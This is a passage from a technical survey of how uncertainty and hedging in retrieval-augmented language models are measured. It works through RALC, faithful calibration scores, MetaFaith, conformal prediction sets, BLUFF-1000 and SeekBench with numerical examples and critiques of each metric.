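Pooling affects AUROC differently, by combining two useful abilities into one score. Suppose a better system gave 94% confidence whenever all the passages supported the right answer and 66% otherwise. Its overall AUROC would be 0.72, but its AUROC within each type of evidence would be 0.5, because its confidence there would be constant. Its confidence would separate strong evidence from weak, but not right answers from wrong ones given the same kind of evidence, and the pooled score would not show this difference.

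For each type of evidence, a benchmark should report the number of questions, accuracy, mean confidence, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC. Splitting the data makes every group smaller, which inflates ECE. The signed gap has no such upward bias, so it is the safer main figure. It is still imprecise, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way for 100 answers at 70% accuracy. It can also hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel within a group, so a plot of accuracy against confidence is worth adding where there is enough data.

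*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports separate Brier scores for different mixtures of helpful and unhelpful passages. On one English dataset, the score for agreement between repeated answers was 0.19 when all ten passages were unhelpful and 0.03 when one of the ten contained the answer. The paper concludes that a single helpful passage makes the model extremely well calibrated, but the Brier score alone can't establish that, because a system that was right 97% of the time would score 0.03 by giving every answer 97% confidence. Both scores also exclude refusals, which became more common with unhelpful passages, so they cover different sets of questions.

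### Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration

Once evaluators know how far the confidence expressed in a system's wording is from its accuracy, they can try to correct the wording. Yeh and colleagues do this with Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC), published in May 2026. RALC retrieves hedging phrases rather than evidence, drawing them from a prepared list and using them to rewrite an existing answer.

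RALC represents an answer's certainty as a Beta distribution, as in the earlier account of how readers' interpretations spread, with mean μ = α / (α + β). The rewriting has four steps:

1. RALC estimates the distribution for the original answer. It can use ratings of the wording by three small language models, the probabilities that the model gave its words, or repeated answers. With repeated answers, α is the number in the largest group that agree and β is the number of others.
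2. It corrects the mean with Platt scaling, μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns the result back into a probability. The constants w and b come from questions with known answers. The sum α + β stays the same.
3. It searches the list for the five phrases whose own distributions are closest to the corrected one. To build the list, Yeh and colleagues had a model insert each phrase into sentences such as "It rains tomorrow", and the three small models rated how sure the results sounded.
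4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of these phrases.

Suppose a model answers "1826" to the Warsaw question in 14 of 20 runs, so α = 14, β = 6 and the mean is 0.70. If the model is usually overconfident, Platt scaling might lower this to 0.50. The rewritten answer could then be "It may have been established in 1826", which warns the reader but still gives the wrong date.

Yeh and colleagues score the result with a version of ECE adapted to distributions and with Faithfulness Divergence (FD), the measure of readers' surprise defined earlier. FD includes the factor α + β, so it penalizes a confident error more when readers agree on how confident it sounds. If readers take a wrong answer to be 80% certain, FD is 1.63 when α = 4 and β = 1, and 1.96 when α = 40 and β = 10.

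Yeh and colleagues tested FD on groups of answers that differed in confidence, agreement and correctness. FD ranked the groups in the expected order, while three alternatives, including a Brier score for distributions, did not. But the expected order came from the same definition of surprise that FD implements, and no human readers reported how surprised they were.

FD can also reward underconfidence. If a system is right 90% of the time and readers take its wording to mean 90% (α = 9, β = 1), its average FD is 0.42. If it switches to wording that readers take to mean 80% (α = 8, β = 2), its average FD falls to 0.29, although that wording is less accurate. Yeh and colleagues say that FD is not a proper scoring rule and should accompany calibration scores rather than replace them.

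The tests of RALC covered five open models and three datasets. When the correction came from the same dataset as the test questions, RALC lowered FD by up to 66% and expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 59%, averaged over the models. It also helped when the correction came from another dataset. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain had much smaller and less consistent effects.

The results on SQuAD 2.0, the only one of the three datasets that supplies a passage with each question, show why ECE is not enough:

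| Signal used in the first step | Reduction in ECE | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the original answer | 43% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Word probabilities | 51% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 59% | 0.50 | 0.59 |

When RALC used the original wording as its signal, it removed almost half of the calibration error but left the answers as uninformative as System B's. Platt scaling raises or lowers confidence but keeps the answers in the same order as long as w is positive, so it can't create a distinction that the signal lacks. Repeated answers contained some information that the original wording did not, and RALC passed part of it on to the reader.

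The evaluation also relies on models it tests. Three of the five tested models rated both the phrases for the list and the final answers. A fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrote the answers and marked them right or wrong. The three raters' scores correlated at 0.85 with human ratings from the benchmark by Tao and colleagues, but their prompt included average human ratings of hedges from the same source.

RALC's correction has no access to the type of evidence either. If the search returns only passage C and the model answers "1826" in all 20 runs, RALC gives that answer the same target as any other unanimous answer, including a correct one based on passages A and B.

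## How wording is compared with the model's own uncertainty

RALC goes wrong in this example because it relies on agreement between repeated answers. Tests of faithful calibration usually estimate a model's own uncertainty in the same way. Researchers can run these tests on any question because they don't have to know whether the answer is true.

### The faithful calibration score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, set out the method that most later work follows. They take a model's answer, ask the same question another 20 times with random sampling, and have a judge model look for contradictions. The internal confidence in a claim A is

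conf(A) = 1 − (sampled answers that contradict A / all sampled answers)

A judge also scores the claim's decisiveness, dec(A). For an answer with N claims, the faithful calibration score is

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Suppose a model answers, "The University of Warsaw, probably Poland's largest, was established in 1816". The year has a decisiveness of 0.95 and 19 of 20 samples agree with it, so there is no gap. The claim about size has a decisiveness of 0.7, but half of the samples contradict it, which leaves a gap of 0.2. F is 1 − (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.90. The score drops whether a claim is hedged too much or too little.

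In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues also use 20 samples, but their judge marks whether each sample supports the claim. "Yes" counts as agreement, "no" as disagreement and "n/a" as half an agreement. The result can differ from the 2024 rule's for longer answers, where some samples may leave the claim out. If 14 samples give 1816, two give another year and four give no year, the confidence is 0.90 under the 2024 rule. Under the *MetaFaith* rule, it is 0.80 if the judge marks the four samples without a year "n/a" and 0.70 if it marks them "no".

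### Models that are nearly always sure

A simple average of F is misleadingly high for a model whose confidence is usually high. Suppose a model never hedges, so its decisiveness is always 1. Of its 1,000 answers, 910 have a confidence of about 0.95, and the other 90 are spread evenly over the nine lower tenths of the scale. The average F is 0.905, although the model's wording never changes with its confidence.

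Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands of internal confidence, average F within each band, and average the ten results. This score, the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG), is 0.50 for the model in the example. Each answer in a lower band counts 91 times as much as one in the top band, so the rare answers in the lower bands strongly affect the score.

Readers should treat 0.5 as the score for constant certainty, and not as the score for every strategy that ignores confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes it as the baseline for any random or constant level of expressed confidence, but the formula doesn't bear this out. With a constant decisiveness d and all ten bands equally weighted,

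cMFG ≈ 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

A model that says "probably" every time, at a decisiveness of 0.7, has a cMFG of 0.71. A model that always sounds 50% sure scores 0.75, and one that picks its decisiveness evenly at random scores about 0.67. A model can therefore raise its cMFG from 0.5 to 0.75 just by hedging everything equally. Only a score above 0.75 rules out equal hedging, so the correlation between decisiveness and confidence is worth reporting too.

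### What MetaFaith found

In the 2024 tests, five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt because they did not hedge. Telling them to hedge when uncertain helped some, and Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, with 1,000 questions per dataset. They used an ordinary prompt and four prompts that asked for uncertainty in different ways. With the ordinary prompt, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best prompt for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, and no single prompt worked best for all models. Average decisiveness and average confidence had a statistically significant correlation for only two of the 16.

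Methods designed for factual calibration did not reliably help. Temperature scaling had mixed effects. Two other methods, which change how a model reasons or how it weights the words of an answer, reduced cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's cMFG scores of 0.00 on the HaluEval dataset, with and without prompts for uncertainty, are suspiciously low. If each answer makes one claim and every band contains answers, cMFG cannot fall below 0.2, however badly the wording fits. Many bands were probably empty, in which case the score depends on how the program treats empty bands. Without HaluEval, Gemini's average for the ordinary prompt would be 0.46 instead of 0.41. Beam search may also have distorted the estimates. Liu and colleagues used it to generate the 20 comparison answers, but it looks for the most likely strings of words instead of drawing at random, so the share of answers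 that agree isn't a direct estimate of how often the model would give an answer.

To improve the scores, Liu and colleagues wrote system prompts, called MetaFaith, that describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. These prompts raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over the ordinary prompt and 0.24 over a simple instruction to express uncertainty. Liu and colleagues reported improvements of up to 61%. Accuracy stayed about the same, and human annotators preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the simple instruction in 83% of comparisons.

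Much of the gain came from the examples of hedges. On PopQA, prompts that kept the examples but dropped the description of self-awareness achieved between 52% and 78% of the full gain, depending on the model. The full prompts scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on that dataset, no higher than a constant medium hedge could score. The human preferences suggest that the responses did improve, but cMFG alone can't show that the hedges were attached to the right claims.

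### Training a model to hedge

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to match its wording to its own uncertainty. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, does not require knowing the correct answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. For each answer, they measured the share of the other nine that agreed with it and used a fixed table to convert that share into a hedge. For example, if six of the nine agree that the University of Warsaw dates from 1816, confidence is 0.67 and the training answer becomes "It is likely that the University of Warsaw was established in 1816". They then trained the model on its own hedged answers.

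After training, three open models' cMFG on PopQA rose to between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 when they were instructed to hedge without training. The largest model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Including the hedge within the answer worked better than appending a separate sentence such as "It is likely".

Two of the three models scored above 0.75, so constant hedging can't explain their results. Part of the gain may come from learning the evaluators' scale, since the same table of hedges was used in both training and scoring. The method can also produce odd answers. One trained model answered a question about a film with "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", which matches its low confidence but doesn't tell the reader who the director was.

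### Internal confidence depends on how it is measured

A model's confidence can also be estimated from the probability it gives to its chosen option, instead of from agreement between samples. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this probability with the confidence that 30 open models stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, in eight classification tasks. When both measures were averaged for each combination of model, task and prompt, their correlation was 0.48. Across individual answers, the correlation averaged only 0.135. A model's stated confidence may therefore be higher on tasks where its probabilities are higher, yet only weakly track its probabilities for individual answers within a task.

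This is partly because both measures often bunch near the top of the scale, especially in models trained to follow instructions. Those models had slightly higher correlations than their untuned versions (0.172 versus 0.118, not a significant difference) but worse factual calibration, with an ECE of 0.287 versus 0.191.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applies three estimates of confidence to the same written chains of reasoning. It also replaces cMFG with a version that covers only the range of confidence a model uses, which avoids the empty bands.

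| Source of the confidence estimate | Score for DeepSeek-R1-8B | Score for QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.445 |
| Hidden states and word probabilities | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.210 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.163 |

DeepSeek's model scores higher on two of the three estimates and QwQ on the third, so which model looks better depends on the estimate. On a set of graduate-level questions, training a Llama model to reason lowered the decisiveness of its wording from 0.80 to 0.46, while the confidence read from its hidden states rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The MetaFaith prompts, which had worked on ordinary models, left the average scores of reasoning models almost unchanged.

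### When every sample reads the same passage

None of these studies adds a search step. In the earlier example with one, the model received only passage C and answered "1826" in all 20 runs. Its internal confidence is then 1, and possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Decisiveness | Faithful calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| "It was established in 1826" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "It was probably established in 1826" | 0.70 | 0.70 |
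| "The only source found gives 1826, which may be wrong" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A careful reader would want the opposite ranking when an answer rests on one unchecked source. Training a RAG system to maximise this score would teach it to drop hedges that the evidence justifies.

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) describes agreement among samples as a measure of how stable text generation is when the evidence is fixed. It defines a "silent error" as a wrong answer on which all samples agree, and "retrieval-state lock-in" as a silent error in which every sample depends on the same faulty search result, either an empty one or one that is coherent but wrong. A model can also repeat an error from training even when the retrieved passages are good. The answers then show the same agreement, but the problem needs a different remedy.

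### How uncertainty should respond to a passage

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025), Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi proposed five axioms for how an uncertainty estimate should change once a model receives a passage. They tested seven estimators on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with ten sampled answers per question. The table shows average uncertainty for Llama 2 on PopQA before and after retrieval, with each estimator on its own scale. Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning, and the degree score measures how much the answers differ.

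| Effect of the passage | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Degree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports an unchanged answer | Fall | 0.735 → 0.408 | 3.791 → 3.158 | 0.230 → 0.043 |
| Contradicts an unchanged answer | Rise | 0.820 → 0.593 | 4.104 → 3.381 | 0.228 → 0.073 |
| Contradicts the old answer, supports the new one | Fall | 1.416 → 0.298 | 5.091 → 3.013 | 0.588 → 0.035 |
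| Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Rise | 1.006 → 0.558 | 4.192 → 3.409 | 0.320 → 0.115 |
| Is irrelevant, and the answer is unchanged | Stay about the same | 0.897 → 0.909 | 3.897 → 4.319 | 0.256 → 0.309 |

All seven estimators fell in both cases where they should have risen, although the falls in predictive entropy were not statistically significant. Results for irrelevant passages were less consistent. With Llama 2, four of the seven estimators showed no significant change on PopQA, two showed none on Natural Questions, and all seven changed on TriviaQA.

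In this table, "contradicts" means only that the answer was wrong. Soudani and colleagues identified these cases using the reference answers and did not check each passage, so some passages may have supported the wrong answer. They report the same pattern when a language model compares the answers with the passages.

Averages over all questions, including those where the answer changed, suggest that almost any passage makes the samples agree. Mistral's degree score on PopQA was 0.48 without a passage, 0.03 with one that contained the answer and 0.05 with an irrelevant one. The averages don't show whether the model kept giving the same answer or kept saying that the passage didn't contain one, but agreement alone could hardly be used to distinguish a useful passage from a useless one.

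Soudani and colleagues then corrected the estimates by multiplying each one by a factor. In the version that worked best, the factor is

1.20 − (0.05 × E + 0.05 × R₁ + 0.90 × R₂)

E is the similarity between the model's answers without and with the passages, and R₁ and R₂ measure how well the passages support each answer. For one estimator based on the similarity of answers, the correction raised AUROC on PopQA from 0.62 to 0.72. When the passages contradicted an answer but the model kept it, uncertainty rose in 25% of cases with the correction, up from 7% without it. In most such cases, uncertainty still did not rise.

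The axioms assume that passages are true and don't contradict one another. Passage C is false, so it violates the first assumption. A model might answer "1816" without passages and switch to "1826" after reading C. In that case, E and R₁ are about 0 and R₂ is about 1. The factor is 0.30, so the correction removes 70% of the remaining uncertainty about a false date. Passages A to D contradict one another, so the axioms don't apply when the model is given all four.

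### Varying the passages as well as the answer

A system can expose some of this hidden uncertainty by changing what the model reads between samples. The confidence in an answer a then becomes an average over possible sets of passages P:

confidence in a = Σ Pr(P | q) × Pr(a | q, P)

Suppose each run gives the model one passage, chosen at random from A, B and C, and the model repeats whatever date it finds. About two thirds of the runs will return 1816 and one third 1826. At a confidence of 0.67, "probably 1816" now scores higher (0.97) than the flat answer (0.72).

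The result depends on how the evaluator chooses the passages. If B copied its date from A, drawing them separately counts one source twice. If every document in the collection repeats the error, resampling won't reveal it. The resampled figure is better understood as the uncertainty of the whole system, which differs from the model's confidence in what it has read. A model that has seen only passage C has no information that another search would have found A, so it seems unfair to call its wording unfaithful. Developers could give the model the resampled figure before it writes the answer.

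Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, developed a method of this kind for systems that search several times before answering. The system first answers normally. The method then returns to a random step and makes one of three changes:

- It rewrites the search query.
- It tells the model to treat the information found so far as unhelpful and search again.
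- It has the model check the final answer against the retrieved documents, and continue searching if the answer fails.

The system continues from the changed step to a new answer. Its confidence is the share of ten such runs whose answers match the original.

Soudani and colleagues tested this on five systems and three datasets, with 500 questions from each dataset. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

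| Method | Average AUROC | Different documents retrieved per question |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the retrieved documents and regenerate the ending | 0.706 | 5.8 |
| Start again from the question | 0.743 | 15.4 |
| Restart from a random step | 0.765 | 16.4 |
| Change a random step, as described above | 0.820 | 24.7 |

The averages fit the idea that fixed documents hide uncertainty, but the methods differ in more than the number of documents. Two of the changes also involve telling the model to criticise its work, which may help by itself. In one of the 15 combinations of system and dataset, keeping the documents gave the best result (0.813 against 0.758). The experiment tested only correctness, so it is unclear whether models would choose better hedges if given these confidence values.

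### Prediction sets and multiple choice

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated answers by turning open questions into multiple-choice ones. The benchmark covers eight RAG methods and eight datasets, from health claims to computer code. It measures uncertainty by how many options the system must keep to include the right answer at a chosen rate, about 90% in most tests.

Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off. In its simpler form, each option's score is 1 minus the probability the model gives it, and about 90% of the correct options score below the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.75, and a model gives 1816 a probability of 0.55, 1826 a probability of 0.30, 1808 a probability of 0.10 and 1863 a probability of 0.05. Only the first two dates score below 0.75, so the prediction set contains those two. A larger set means more uncertainty.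 *URAG* averages the set sizes from this form and from another that adds up the probabilities of the most likely options.

Retrieval often raised accuracy and shrank the sets, but not always. These are results for a simple RAG system built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Set size without retrieval | Set size with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
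| SciFact (scientific claims) | 45% | 70% | 2.59 | 1.94 |
| DialFact (claims in dialogue) | 47% | 72% | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| HealthVer (health claims) | 45% | 54% | 2.62 | 2.65 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics and science) | 34% | 40% | 3.48 | 3.54 |

RAG methods with higher average accuracy tended to produce smaller sets (correlation −0.76). The main exception was REPLUG, which processes each passage separately and combines the resulting probabilities. On a code dataset, REPLUG and another method, RAPTOR, were both 73% accurate, but REPLUG's sets averaged 4.63 options and RAPTOR's averaged 2.70. REPLUG's sets also contained the right answer more often (97% against 94%), which explains part of the difference in size.

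Nguyen and colleagues also added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that each search returned. This made little difference on a coding task that the model already did well without retrieval. On the other two datasets tested, accuracy fell and the sets grew for most methods. Uncertainty on those two datasets responded to worse evidence, unlike in many of the tests by Soudani and colleagues, although the different models and measures prevent a direct comparison.

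Multiple choice makes it easy to say which answer is right and gives every option a probability, but it also changes the task. If the search returns only passage C, a model writing freely may never produce 1816, but a list of options that includes the date may prompt what the model learned in training. The list also rules out answers such as "the sources disagree" or "the passages don't say". Terranova and colleagues found that internal probabilities lost their advantage over hedges without the answer options, so a good result on *URAG* may not carry over to ordinary questions. The benchmark also doesn't assess wording, so two systems with identical prediction sets would get the same score even if one told the user "1816" and the other "possibly 1816".

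## How tests vary the evidence and watch the wording

A prediction set can show that a model became less certain when its passages got worse, but the reader sees only the answer. Researchers can test whether the answer's wording changes with the evidence by asking a model the same question twice, once with good passages and once with degraded ones, and comparing the answers.

Let dᵢ(good) be the decisiveness of the answer to question i with good passages, and dᵢ(bad) its decisiveness with degraded ones. Over N questions, a simple measure of evidence sensitivity is

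S = (1/N) × Σ [dᵢ(good) − dᵢ(bad)]

Suppose a system writes "it was established in 1816" (0.95) when given passages A and B, and "it was probably established in 1816" (0.70) when also given passage C. That question adds the difference, 0.25, to the average. If the system worded both answers the same way, the question would add 0.

Asking the same questions in both conditions makes the measure more precise, because some questions draw more hedging than others whatever the passages contain. Suppose decisiveness has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, and the two answers to the same question correlate at 0.8. With 100 questions, the margin of error for S is about ±0.025. If the evaluator used a different set of 100 questions for each condition, the margin would be about ±0.055.

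### What has to stay the same

The comparison is fair only if nothing changes except the quality of the evidence. Degraded passages often differ from the originals in length, number, order or style, and a model may respond to any of these. An evaluator can check for this by adding a third version, in which they rewrite the good passages without changing their content. If the rewrite alters the wording of the answers as much as the degraded version does, S isn't measuring sensitivity to evidence.

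The prompt must also stay the same when the evidence changes. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tests models on counterfactual medical evidence and lets them answer "Higher", "Lower", "No Difference" or "Uncertain". One of its prompts tells the model to question each article and lean towards "Uncertain" if the evidence looks weak, contradictory or implausible. A model that hedges more under this prompt may only be following the instruction. To isolate the effect of the evidence, an evaluator would have to use the sceptical prompt with both good and bad articles.

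Different kinds of bad evidence also have very different effects. *RAGStress* (2026) measured accuracy under 15 controlled conditions and found that false facts lowered it by about 25 to nearly 70 percentage points more than irrelevant material did, depending on the system. Subtle and obvious versions of the same fault differed by at most 4 points. An average over several kinds of bad passages therefore depends on the mix, just as a pooled ECE does.

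### What the model already knows

Parametric knowledge makes S hard to interpret. Suppose two models receive passages A and B in the good condition and only passage C in the degraded one. One model learned the founding year in training, ignores passage C and writes "it was established in 1816" both times. The other copies the date from whatever passages it receives, so it gives 1816 and then the false date 1826, equally firmly. Both models have an S of 0, but only the first had a reason to stay confident. The evaluator therefore has to record whether the answer changed as well as how firmly the model worded it.

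Models often follow the retrieved passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that they may do so even when the text conflicts with their existing knowledge. It describes a model that committed to a wrong answer as if the passage had overwritten that knowledge.

One remedy is to ask each question without passages too and report separate results for questions the model can and can't answer alone, but this removes only part of the problem. *RAGStress* found that a model with 4.5 points more accuracy without retrieval could be 45 points less robust to corrupted passages, so two models that know the same facts may still respond very differently to a false passage. Clean passages hid this difference by raising DeepSeek R1 from 77.1% to almost 100% and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B by 56.3 points, which left the two models too close to tell apart.

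Tests can also ask about invented people or recent events that the model can't have learned about in training. A confident answer must then come from the passages or from a guess. This makes S easier to interpret, but it leaves out the common case where a model must weigh a passage against its own knowledge.

### Seven versions of the same question

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how stated confidence changes with several kinds of evidence. They started with questions that came with a supporting passage, and then altered or replaced the passage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered each version and stated their confidence. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 school-level science questions from the SciQ dataset:

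| Evidence given | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Original passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the original sentences | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Original passage plus false versions of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False versions of all the sentences | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage from another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

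When false sentences replaced the original passage, confidence fell by 11 points, too little to match the 24-point fall in accuracy.

When the model received both the original passage and contradictory sentences, its confidence fell by less than a point and its accuracy hardly changed. Factual calibration therefore did not require lower confidence, but by the standard of evidence, the answer should have noted that the text contradicted itself. An S close to 0 can thus be a success or a failure, so the evaluator has to choose a standard before interpreting it.

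Kim and colleagues argue that a model should be as confident with an irrelevant passage as with no passage. Here, irrelevant passages lowered confidence by 6 points. That could be a fault, but a search that finds nothing useful can also be a reason for doubt, especially if a search would normally find the fact. Passages from an entirely different field affected the models less than passages from the same field that answered another question.

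False evidence can raise confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 answered 7.8% correctly without help and stated an average confidence of 74%. With false reasoning in its prompt, its accuracy fell to 2.3% and its confidence rose to 93.1%. On SciQ, where it could answer most questions without help, false passages lowered its confidence slightly, from 85.1% to 82.7%.

These comparisons don't hold everything else fixed. The passage with added contradictions is about 50% longer than the original, and the incomplete one is about half as long. Language models also helped write the altered evidence, so it may differ in style. Both tested models date from 2024, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

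Kim and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test in which both versions of the evidence contained the right answer and only its reliability changed. For the Warsaw question, one version might attribute 1816 to a university archive and the other to an anonymous post. The pairs varied the credibility of the source, the amount of detail, how recent the findings were, and whether they came from an experiment or a witness. Stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers were both significantly higher with the stronger evidence, but the probabilities that the models assigned to the words they generated did not rise.

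Stronger evidence did not always produce better answers. When the models stated their confidence, they were less accurate with the more authoritative source than with the anonymous one, and less accurate with more detail than with less. Kim and colleagues suggest that extra detail may make the answer harder to find. In these cases, higher confidence matched the strength of the evidence but made factual calibration worse.

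### BLUFF-1000

*BLUFF-1000*, a 2025 workshop paper, applies the paired design to wording as well as stated confidence. It has 500 questions, each with a clear set of sources and an ambiguous one, so a model gives 1,000 answers. Each set has a reference response suited to it. The researchers tested seven models and gave them the sources directly, so the test measures how well a model uses sources but not how well a system finds them.

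The project page for Algoverse's *BLUFF-1000* describes the main metrics as follows:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity Sensitivity Index (ASI) | Whether confidence falls and hedging rises when the sources are ambiguous |
| Source Set on Hedging | Change in the hedging rate between clear and ambiguous sources |
| Hedge precision | Share of hedges that fall on wrong answers |
| Hedge recall | Share of wrong answers that contain a hedge |
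| Verbal Uncertainty Index (VUI) | F1 score of hedge detection |
| Lexical Overconfidence Index | Overconfident language in wrong answers |
| Refusal count | Share of answers whose confidence falls below the 15th percentile |
| Refusal sensitivity | Difference in refusal rate between ambiguous and clear sources |

Neither the abstract nor the project page gives exact formulas, and the page shows the models' scores only as images. The code's README, *BLUFF-1000 Benchmark* (2025), lists metrics such as ECE and the Brier score but doesn't include the formulas or results. The calculations below therefore follow the verbal definitions.

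The abstract describes the findings as "not definitive" and as "initial indications" that the models' uncertainty doesn't match the quality of their sources, but the project page calls the mismatch "fundamental". The abstract's cautious wording is the better guide, because without the scores readers can't judge how large the mismatch is or whether it differs between models.

It is also unclear exactly what makes a source set ambiguous. The README describes "partially conflicting passages", while the project page also mentions unreliable and irrelevant content. Each of these problems calls for different wording in the model's answer.

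The ASI combines the fall in a system's stated confidence with the rise in its hedging rate, which can hide which change occurred. If the score were their average, a system whose confidence fell by 0.35 and whose hedging rate rose by 0.05 would score 0.20, the same as one whose confidence fell by 0.05 and whose hedging rate rose by 0.35. Most users never see the stated confidence, so they would see only the change in hedging.

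### When a justified hedge lowers the score

Hedge precision counts a hedge as appropriate only if the answer is wrong. But contradictory sources justify a hedge even when the model picks the right source. If a model reads passages A, B and C and answers "probably 1816, though one source gives 1826", the answer is correct, so the hedge lowers the model's hedge precision. Under the ASI, the same hedge counts in the model's favor because it responds to ambiguous sources.

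The metrics can diverge widely. Suppose a system answers 100 questions with each set of sources, getting 90 right with clear sources and 70 right with ambiguous ones. It hedges every answer based on ambiguous sources and none of the others, so it is as sensitive to the evidence as a system can be. Only 30 of its 100 hedged answers are wrong, so its hedge precision is 0.30. It hedged 30 of its 40 errors, so its recall is 0.75, and its VUI is only 0.43.

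The VUI can also reward hedging that carries no information. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, and hedges 50, of which 24 are wrong:

precision = 24/50 = 0.48

recall = 24/40 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.48 × 0.60 / (0.48 + 0.60) = 0.53

If the model hedged all 100 answers, precision would fall to 0.40, but recall would rise to 1 and F1 to 0.57. F1 would improve even though the hedges would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. The original hedges appeared in 60% of the wrong answers and 43% of the right ones.

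The score for hedging everything also depends on how often the model is wrong. If w is the error rate,

F1 when every answer has a hedge = 2w / (1 + w)

If each hedge is counted as a prediction that the answer is wrong, a model that always hedges gets an F1 score of 0.33 when 20% of its answers are wrong and 0.75 when 60% are wrong. It would therefore appear to hedge better whenever worse sources caused more errors.

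The simple change in hedging rate avoids this problem, and *BLUFF-1000* already reports it. Reporting hedging rates separately for right and wrong answers, with clear and ambiguous sources, would also show whether models hedge more when the evidence is ambiguous, when they are wrong, or both. The example entry in the README also includes a human confidence value (0.6) and a human hedge label ("Likely"). Labels like these would be a better standard for judging a single hedge than whether the answer happened to be right.

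### Refusal by percentile

*BLUFF-1000* counts an answer as a refusal if its confidence is below the 15th percentile. If the percentile comes from the model's own answers, this largely fixes the refusal rate in advance. A model whose confidence ranges from 20% to 60% and another that ranges from 90% to 99% would both have a refusal rate of about 15%.

Ties are the main exception. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence on 800 answers and 80% on the other 200. The 15th percentile is then 80%, so no answer falls below it and the refusal rate is 0. Since models tend to repeat a few round numbers, the refusal rate may reflect how they round more than how cautious they are.

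Refusal sensitivity, the difference in refusal rates between the two source sets, can still be informative, but it can't exceed about 0.30. With a single threshold for all 1,000 answers, about 150 count as refusals. Even if all of these came from ambiguous sources, the refusal rate would be 30% for ambiguous sources and 0 for clear ones. If the evaluator instead calculated a separate threshold for each source set, both rates would be about 15% and the difference would always be close to 0.

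The choice of threshold also affects answer correctness, which is averaged only over the questions that count as answered. If a model's confidence is informative, removing its least confident 15% of answers raises this average, even if users would have seen all of the answers.

### SeekBench and the decision to answer

A search agent chooses its own queries and can search again if the results are poor, so its decision to stop and answer also signals certainty. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench to test whether agents stop and answer when their evidence is good enough.

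At each turn t, SeekBench labels the search results as clear (C = 1) or unclear (C = 0), and as sufficient (Q = 1) or insufficient (Q = 0). The evidence state is the sum:

Eₜ = Cₜ + Qₜ

A state of 0 is poor, 1 is partial and 2 is good. The ideal agent answers if and only if the state is 2. For one run of an agent, the calibration error is

CE = Σₖ P(E = k) × |P(answer | E = k) − π(k)|

where k runs from 0 to 2, and π(k) is 1 for k = 2 and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, this measure has nothing to do with stated confidence. Within a single run, the formula reduces to the share of turns at which the agent made the wrong choice, either by answering without good evidence or by continuing to search when it had good evidence.

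Experts labelled 190 runs with more than 1,800 steps in total. GPT-4.1-mini's labels were checked against theirs and agreed with a kappa of 0.731, and it then labelled 28,493 runs on seven question sets. All the agents use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and four of them were trained to search with reinforcement learning. In the table, "overconfident" means the agent answered without ever reaching good evidence, and "overcautious" means it reached good evidence but never answered.

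| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
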